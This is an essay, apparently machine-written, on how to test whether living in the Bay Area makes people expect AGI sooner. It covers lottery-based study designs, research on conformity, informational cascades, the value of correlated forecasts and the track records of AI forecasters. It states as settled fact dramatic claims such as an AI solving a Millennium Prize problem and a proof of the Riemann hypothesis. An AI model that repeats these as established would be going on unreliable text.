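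For a fair test, MATS would first match fellows with mentors, then ask each pair whether they would accept either city, and assign those who say yes to a city by coin toss. Mentors would have to give equal time to fellows in both cities. Otherwise, Berkeley fellows might change their minds because they saw more of their mentors.

The coin toss would measure the effect of three months in Berkeley rather than London on fellows willing to live in either. This effect is probably smaller than that of Berkeley compared with most cities, because London has Google DeepMind and an office for MATS scholars that MATS described as the largest AI safety hub outside the Bay Area. Assigning some willing fellows to work remotely would provide a comparison with places that have few AI researchers, but they would also lose daily contact with other fellows.

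### The H-1B visa lottery

American companies use the H-1B visa to employ skilled foreigners. They register workers each March, and when there are too many registrations the government selects among them at random. A researcher could take the workers registered for Bay Area jobs and compare those who were selected with those who were not.

The lottery has recently become harder to use because winners are now better paid than losers on average, and pay may be related to timelines. Until 2026, each worker had one entry and an equal chance, according to Employer Law Report's *New Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Weighted Odds* explains that workers now get one to four entries, depending on how their salary compares with others in the same occupation and area.

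Suppose 100 workers at the top wage level expect AGI in 2031 on average, and 100 at the bottom level expect it in 2037. If 60% of the top group and 15% of the bottom group win the lottery, the winners will average about 2032 and the losers about 2035. Winning will seem to have shortened timelines by three years, even though the gap existed before anyone moved. Comparing winners and losers at the same wage level removes this error. People with advanced American degrees also have an extra chance of selection, so the researcher should compare winners and losers within that group separately.

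A recent graduate who loses the visa lottery may already work in San Francisco on a student visa, and can sometimes stay for a year or more and enter again. For a long time, then, winners could be only slightly more likely than losers to live there. It is also too early to learn much from the 2026 lottery because winners could not start work on their new visas before October 1, according to the National Law Review.

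One advantage of the visa lottery over a fellowship is that a company that loses the draw may still employ the same person in its London or Toronto office, where she keeps her job, her shares and perhaps her access to unreleased models. Comparing her with a winner at the same company would come close to isolating the effect of the city. But the result would apply only to foreigners at companies that have to use the lottery. It would leave out many academics and some safety researchers, because universities and some nonprofit organisations are exempt, according to JD Supra's *USCIS Implements Wage‑Level H‑1B Lottery*.

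### Roommates and desks

Assigning desks or bedrooms at random can isolate some of the social influence within the place effect. People in a laboratory's San Francisco office share a city and an employer, but they sit beside different people. A researcher can record everyone's forecasts before they meet, then check whether newcomers seated beside someone who expected AGI in 2029 later give earlier dates than newcomers seated beside someone who expected it in 2040. This also avoids the reflection problem, because newcomers can't have influenced forecasts their neighbours made before meeting them. MATS provides housing for its fellows and could assign their rooms at random too.

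Sciences Po, an elite French university, puts new students into groups of about 16 in alphabetical order for a week of games and tours before term starts. In *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2023) surveyed the 2013 entrants about six months later, asking them to rate their political opinions from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Being in the same group made two students 17 percentage points more likely to be friends and brought their opinions 0.09 points closer. If the group affected opinions only through lasting friendships, then friendship brought two students about half a point closer (0.09 ÷ 0.17), by the same calculation as for offers and residence.

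Alphabetical order isn't quite a lottery, but Algan and colleagues found almost no sign that it had put similar students together. Friendship mostly stopped opinions from drifting apart, and it had no significant effect on pairs whose opinions were far apart at the start. If beliefs about AI timelines work the same way, a firm sceptic who sits beside a believer may not change their mind, while two mild believers may keep each other from losing interest.

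The average gap between all pairs of students also fell over those months, from about 2.2 points to 1.9, going by what they remembered of their earlier opinions. Few of these pairs had been in the same group, so the groups can't explain most of the fall. It could have come from the courses all the students took, the news, or the general mood there. A study that assigned desks at random in a San Francisco office would similarly miss any influence that reaches everyone in the office, so it could find little social influence even if there was a lot.

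Roommates at American universities also seem to have only a small effect on each other's politics. TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* summarises a survey of more than 1,600 first-year students at two universities. Only 24% changed how they described their politics during the year, but students tended to move slightly towards the views of roommates assigned to them more or less at random.

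More intense contact can have a larger effect, though it may not last. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021), in *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, persuaded three Norwegian army battalions to assign recruits to squads at random. Some of the 781 men trained and shared a room with women for eight weeks, while others lived in all-male squads. Before training, 63% of the men disagreed that single-sex teams perform better. Afterwards the share was 52% in all-male squads and 14 percentage points higher in mixed ones. The women's presence had mainly prevented a decline, so a researcher who followed only the men in mixed squads would have seen hardly any change. The difference was gone six months into their service, when the men had moved to new squads.

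In the Hajj study, changes were still present after five to eight months, so the effects of exposure don't always wear off so quickly. To see whether changes in timelines last, the researcher should survey fellows at the end of the programme and again a year later, including those who have gone home.

### How many people it takes

Fellowship cohorts are small for this purpose. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two equal groups, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The standard formula is:

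people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If applicants' dates for AGI have a standard deviation of four years, 0.3 standard deviations is 1.2 years, the same as the shift in the earlier example. The researcher has to plan for that 1.2-year difference between people with and without an offer, not the two-year effect of residence. Planning for two years would give a sample of about 63 people per group, and a study that small would probably miss the effect.

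If half of a 120-person MATS cohort could work in either city, a coin toss would put 30 in each. Reaching 175 in each would take six cohorts, or about two years at the recent rate of three a year. The researcher should compare fellows only with others in the same cohort, since a new model could shorten everyone's timelines between cohorts. Surveying fellows before the programme and adjusting for the dates they gave would cut the number needed to about 90 per group, or three cohorts, if their earlier and later dates have a correlation of 0.7.

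### What can go wrong

MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply and routinely accepts people who have applied several times. If 40% of those who lose the lottery end up in the Bay Area instead of 10%, the same two-year effect of residence will produce a difference of only 0.6 years between the groups, and the study will need about 700 people in each. Surveying everyone before the next cohort begins would reduce this problem. Applicants who hope to reapply may also give the forecast they think MATS wants to hear, so an outside researcher should run the survey and keep the answers confidential.

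Losers also have little reason to keep answering questions from a programme that turned them down. Even people whom MATS accepted often don't reply. Only 46% of the alumni covered by its 2024 survey responded, and only 16 of the 36 scholars who stayed on that year completed the survey at the end. Suppose winners expect AGI in 2033 on average and losers in 2035, but half of the losers have left AI and expect it in 2037. If those people don't reply, the remaining losers will average 2033 and the results won't show the two-year effect. Paying losers as much as winners for each reply would help.

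Winners may also influence losers. A fellow in Berkeley may tell a friend who missed out that everyone there expects AGI by 2030. If the fellowship moves winners' forecasts two years earlier, and contact with winners moves losers' forecasts half a year earlier, comparing the two groups will show a difference of only a year and a half.

The researcher can test for this problem by asking applicants, before the draw, which other applicants they talk to. Among losers who each named one friend, and whose friends had the same odds of winning, chance decides whose friend goes to Berkeley. The researcher can then compare these losers' later forecasts. If those whose friends went to Berkeley shorten their timelines more than those whose friends stayed at home, some of Berkeley's influence is reaching people who never moved there.

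## Learning or conformity, and how much weight the belief deserves

Suppose a fair lottery chose who spent a year in Berkeley, and showed that the year made people expect AGI two years sooner. That would prove a place effect, but the winners might have learned something true, or they might only have picked up the local opinion. Someone in Toronto who wants to know when AGI will arrive should give weight to the winners' new dates only if they learned something true.

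### Evidence, trust and approval

A newcomer to an AI laboratory could learn from evidence, and start saying that advanced AI will arrive in 2029 because a colleague showed her an unreleased model that took ten minutes to fix a bug she had spent a week on. She could also defer to the colleague, who believes in that date and is usually right. Or she may conform to win approval, after noticing that people who say 2045 get teased at lunch.

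In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished the last of these from the other two. Their paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, defined informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to meet someone's expectations, where meeting them brings good feeling and failing to brings alienation. Learning from a colleague's demonstration and deferring to his opinion are both informational.

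In their experiment, 101 psychology students had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 rounds the student saw or heard three other people give the same wrong answer. Some students sat with these people, who were working for the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed what the others had supposedly chosen. The table gives the average number of times students made the same mistake as the others.

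| Setting | Average errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Behind partitions, after writing their own answer on a pad and later erasing it | 3.90 |
| Behind partitions, after writing their own answer on paper | 1.37 |

People who judge lines alone make almost no errors. The partitions removed only about one error in six, so most of the influence didn't depend on the students seeing each other's reactions. Deutsch and Gerard thought the students were partly treating the others' answers as information. But many students hadn't realised that the others couldn't identify their answers, so the wish for approval may explain more of the errors than the table suggests.

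The prize was theatre tickets for every member of the five best groups. It doubled the errors, although it should have made people more careful. Seven of the 15 students in that setting mentioned feeling an obligation to the group, and none did in the same setting without the prize. The students were strangers, and laboratory staff who share a mission and own stock in their employer have much stronger ties.

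Students also followed the others more when they had to judge the lines from memory. Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty about one's own judgment to increase both kinds of influence, and nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They added, but didn't test, that other people's answers deserve less trust as information if the question is just as hard for them. A newcomer who finds AGI hard to predict should ask whether her colleagues have any reason to find it easier.

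### Telling them apart

Learning, deference and conformity should leave different traces.

| Test | Learning from evidence | Deference | Conformity for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues can't see the answer | No change | No change | Moves back towards the person's own view |
| The person earns money for accuracy | Little change | Little change | Moves back towards the person's own view |
| The person leaves the region | Lasts until new evidence arrives | Lasts as long as the trust does | Fades |
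| Early access to models, compared with friends' opinions | Access predicts the change | Friends' opinions predict it | Friends' opinions predict it |

A researcher could test the effect of privacy by telling a random half of a laboratory's staff that colleagues will see their forecasts and promising to keep the other half's forecasts private. If the first half gives AGI within five years a 60% chance on average and the second half gives it 45%, expecting colleagues to see the forecasts raises the average by 15 percentage points. The researcher should repeat the test in Toronto, where people may be hiding short timelines to avoid looking foolish.

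People also have to believe the promise of secrecy. A researcher can make it credible by having each person toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails say truthfully whether they think AGI is at least 50% likely within five years. If 70 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin, and about 20 of the other 50 answered yes truthfully. The researcher learns that roughly 40% hold this view without learning which people do.

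A newcomer who wants to fit in may eventually convince herself that advanced AI is coming soon, and then her private answer will match her public one. The psychology textbook section *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* links private acceptance with informational influence, but only as the usual pattern. So a difference between private and public answers is good evidence of conformity, but matching answers are weaker evidence against it.

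Payment has to go to individuals, given the result with the theatre tickets. Nobody can pay out on an AGI date for years, so the researcher would use events that will be settled within months. Suppose the payment is $100 × (1 − e²), where e is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). An engineer who believes the chance is 40% can expect $76 if she says 40% and $72 if she says 60%. Saying 60% to please her team would cost her only $4, which many people would pay, so the stakes need to be much higher.

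The same short-range questions can directly test whether people are learning. If people learn something true about AI by living in Berkeley, lottery winners should become better than losers at predicting the next year's results. If the winners start to expect AGI sooner but don't predict those results any better, they probably haven't learned much that bears on the near future, though they could still have learned something that matters only later.

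It is harder to interpret whether the belief persists after someone leaves, because she may lose her source of evidence along with her colleagues' approval, or she may still talk to them every day. Researchers should therefore compare people who leave and lose contact with people who leave but stay in touch, and ask both groups about their beliefs in private.

Suppose a laboratory gives some staff early access to a new model. Staff with access raise their probability of AGI within five years by 20 percentage points if their friends are believers and by 16 if their friends are sceptics. Staff without access raise it by 7 and 3 points respectively. Access adds 13 points and believing friends add 4, which would suggest that evidence is the main cause. But managers may give early access to enthusiasts, so the laboratory should choose at random who gets it. Friends can also describe what they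 have seen the model do, so their influence can include evidence as well as opinion.

Much of the evidence is public, and people can respond to it without wanting anyone's approval. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, points to AI companies' growing revenue and to METR's estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every three months. He argues that very long timelines now require that growth to slow dramatically, and that anyone who predicts a slowdown has to justify it. Yarrow Bouchard replied that an investment bubble or useful but narrow products could also explain the revenue, and that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it. People in Toronto can see this evidence too, so it can't explain a gap between the cities unless people in San Francisco pay more attention to it or interpret it differently.

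### How sensible people can all be wrong

A large group can agree on a mistake even if every member reasons well and nobody cares about fitting in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to show how this can happen. In an informational cascade, it makes sense for each person to copy the people before her, whatever her own information suggests.

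When the model is applied to timelines, people say one at a time whether AGI will arrive within five years. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each person has an independent private signal, such as a week spent testing an AI system, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Everyone hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

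The first person reports her signal. If the second person's signal agrees, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, he knows of one signal each way and follows his own, so his answer reveals his signal in either case. If both have said yes, the third person says yes even if her own signal is no, because yes still leads by two to one. Her answer reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

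For each pair that starts afresh, the probabilities are:

both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

one of each: 0.42, and the next pair starts afresh

wrong cascades ÷ all cascades = 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

In the 1992 model, people break ties by tossing a coin, which makes the second person's answer less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to about 24.7%. A cascade starts quickly whether people break ties this way or by following their own signal. Under the own-signal rule, the chance that ten people will answer without starting one is only about 1.3%.

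Joining the cascade is reasonable for each individual, because the cascade is right 84.5% of the time and her own signal only 70%. But if 100 people revealed their signals and took a majority vote, the group would be right more than 99.99% of the time. In a cascade, the hundredth person's answer is based on the signals of the two people who started it, and the 97 answers in between add no information.

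Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose the first two people say yes, a thousand others follow, and then a public test of the same 70% quality points to no. The next person now has two signals for yes and one for no. If her own signal is also no, the evidence is balanced, so she follows her signal and says no. If the thousand had revealed their signals and about 700 had favoured yes, one more test would have made no noticeable difference. So if many people drop a belief after one modest disappointment, it probably rested on little evidence.

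People behave in similar ways outside the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes patients who refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list refused them. It also cites experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes rather than their own information.

AI workers are in a better position than patients on a waiting list, because they can ask each other for reasons. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, people who see each other's signals as well as their choices eventually settle on the right answer. Forecasters can also reveal more by saying "35%" rather than just "no". But this works only if the signals are independent. If a hundred engineers test the same model on the same kind of coding problem, the model's unusual strength at coding could mislead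 all of them, however openly they talk.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Most communities fall somewhere between a hundred separate judgments and one judgment repeated a hundred times. Suppose n people make forecasts whose errors each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two people's errors is r. The average of their forecasts then has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

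The average of m independent forecasts has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3.

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

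At a correlation of 0.3, another 900 people add almost nothing, because a group can never be worth more than 1 ÷ r independent opinions, or about 3.3. Finding people who make different mistakes helps much more. Ten outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other are worth 5.3 independent opinions, which is more than 100 insiders are worth at 0.3. If the insiders say 2030 and the outsiders say 2040, the best weighted average is about 2036. This assumes that each outsider is as reliable as each insider and that the two groups' errors are unrelated.

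The relevant correlation is between people's errors, since people can also agree because they are all correct. Nobody can measure errors in AGI dates before AGI arrives, but older forecasts give some idea of how correlated forecasters' errors are. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Taking the median therefore cancelled out much of the individual error.

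Averaging researchers' forecasts failed badly in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved such a problem in September 2026, and two months later a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Surveying more researchers would not have helped, because most of those surveyed were wrong in the same direction.

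### Correcting for selection

Selection needs a different correction, because selected people can form their views independently and still give a misleading average. In the earlier bell-curve example, a group of equally well-informed people expected AGI in 2040 on average, and those who went to San Francisco to work on it expected it in 2031. Treating the San Francisco group as three or four people would widen the margin of error around 2031 but wouldn't change the date. The right correction is to use 2040, the average of everyone who considered the question.

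The best way to correct for social influence is to use what people thought before they talked to each other. If newcomers predict advanced AI in 2036 when they arrive and in 2030 a year later, and no new evidence has appeared, their first forecasts are the ones to average. If nobody recorded those, an outsider can keep the 2030 date but count it as a few independent opinions rather than hundreds.

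A comment on Clarke's post about deference gives an example of selection among experts. About 70% of philosophers of religion believe in God or lean towards it, compared with 16% of all respondents to a survey of philosophers. Believers have more reason to specialise in the subject, so an outsider can't simply defer to the specialists. However, some specialists may believe because of what they learned.

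A suspect origin also doesn't show that a belief is false. Suppose an outsider gives AGI within five years a 30% chance, then meets an engineer who expects it. If people in the engineer's position have an 80% chance of holding that belief whether or not AGI is near, her opinion carries no information and the outsider should stay at 30%. If they have an 80% chance of holding it when AGI is near and a 40% chance when it isn't, her opinion doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, and the outsider should move to 46%. Discovering that she conforms can remove that 16-point increase, but it gives the outsider no reason to go below 30%.

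Her reasons also need to be assessed separately from how she came to the belief, because she may have first said "2029" to please her team and later found a sound argument for it. The same is true of a sceptic's reasons.

### Who has been right so far

Forecasting records offer a way to check a belief regardless of where it came from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. On that measure they resembled the Bay Area believers, although they came from an online audience rather than one region.

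| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software faults fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges solved | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
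| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, and their largest miss on a test was an underestimate. They underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated public concern. They also underestimated one danger, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

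Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This result bears most directly on whether short timelines are a reason to trust someone. However, 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so the comparison is within an unusual group.

In Todd's October 2026 scoring, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it even more than the experts did. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

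When Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, readers accused him of believing company hype. Yet he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% that September. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the advances in mathematics. Most forecasters thought AI would need until the end of the year to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July.

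The 2022 tournament shows the same pattern. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts about carbon removal but less accurate about AI, so part of each group's record may reflect a general attitude to technology rather than insight into a particular technology.

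"Slightly too optimistic" may be too mild a description of some company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only the Olympiad medal came true. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The website covers the most attention-grabbing claims, which are likely to be the most exaggerated. It also counts late events as misses, so a prediction that comes true after 18 months instead of six is graded a miss even though it fits Todd's rule.

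The most aggressive forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%.

### What the record supports

On what AI will be able to do in a year, insiders' views deserve more weight than those of superforecasters or the public, though the dates company leaders give should be moved somewhat later. Williams (2026) reaches a similar view from a sceptical position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He thinks people with short timelines have the better record on AI's capabilities, but that the speed and scale of the effects are still open questions.

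Even the near-term record is weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. Forecasts of test scores, task lengths and revenue all depend largely on how fast AI improved in 2025 and 2026, so anyone who expected fast progress did well on most of them at once. If errors on 20 questions have an average correlation of 0.6, the questions are worth about 1.6 independent ones under the formula for correlated opinions. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he had placed many of his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. If progress had slowed, the superforecasters might have been more accurate.

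It has not always been so clear whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate the speed of AI progress. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

Forecasters can also agree about how AI will score on tests but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about AI's ability to do real work, and predicting the scores correctly doesn't settle that dispute.

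Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reason to doubt the tests. He compared the task lengths implied by test results with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing.

Forecasters could all have predicted this year's test scores perfectly and still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, because they make different assumptions about real work. Suppose AI can do 33-hour tasks on tests but only one-hour tasks in real work, and AGI means AI that can do a month's work, or about 167 hours. If test results are the right guide and task length doubles every four months, AGI is about nine months away. If real work is the right guide and task length doubles just as fast, AGI is about two and a half years away. If task length in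 real work doubles only once a year, the wait is more than seven years.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees they were right. A person can therefore have a good record of predicting AI's capabilities and a poor one of predicting its wider effects on society, or the reverse.

The most accurate short-range forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about long-range risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled tournament questions with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

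Even two people who share a scenario, a model and a scorecard can disagree about timing. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s.
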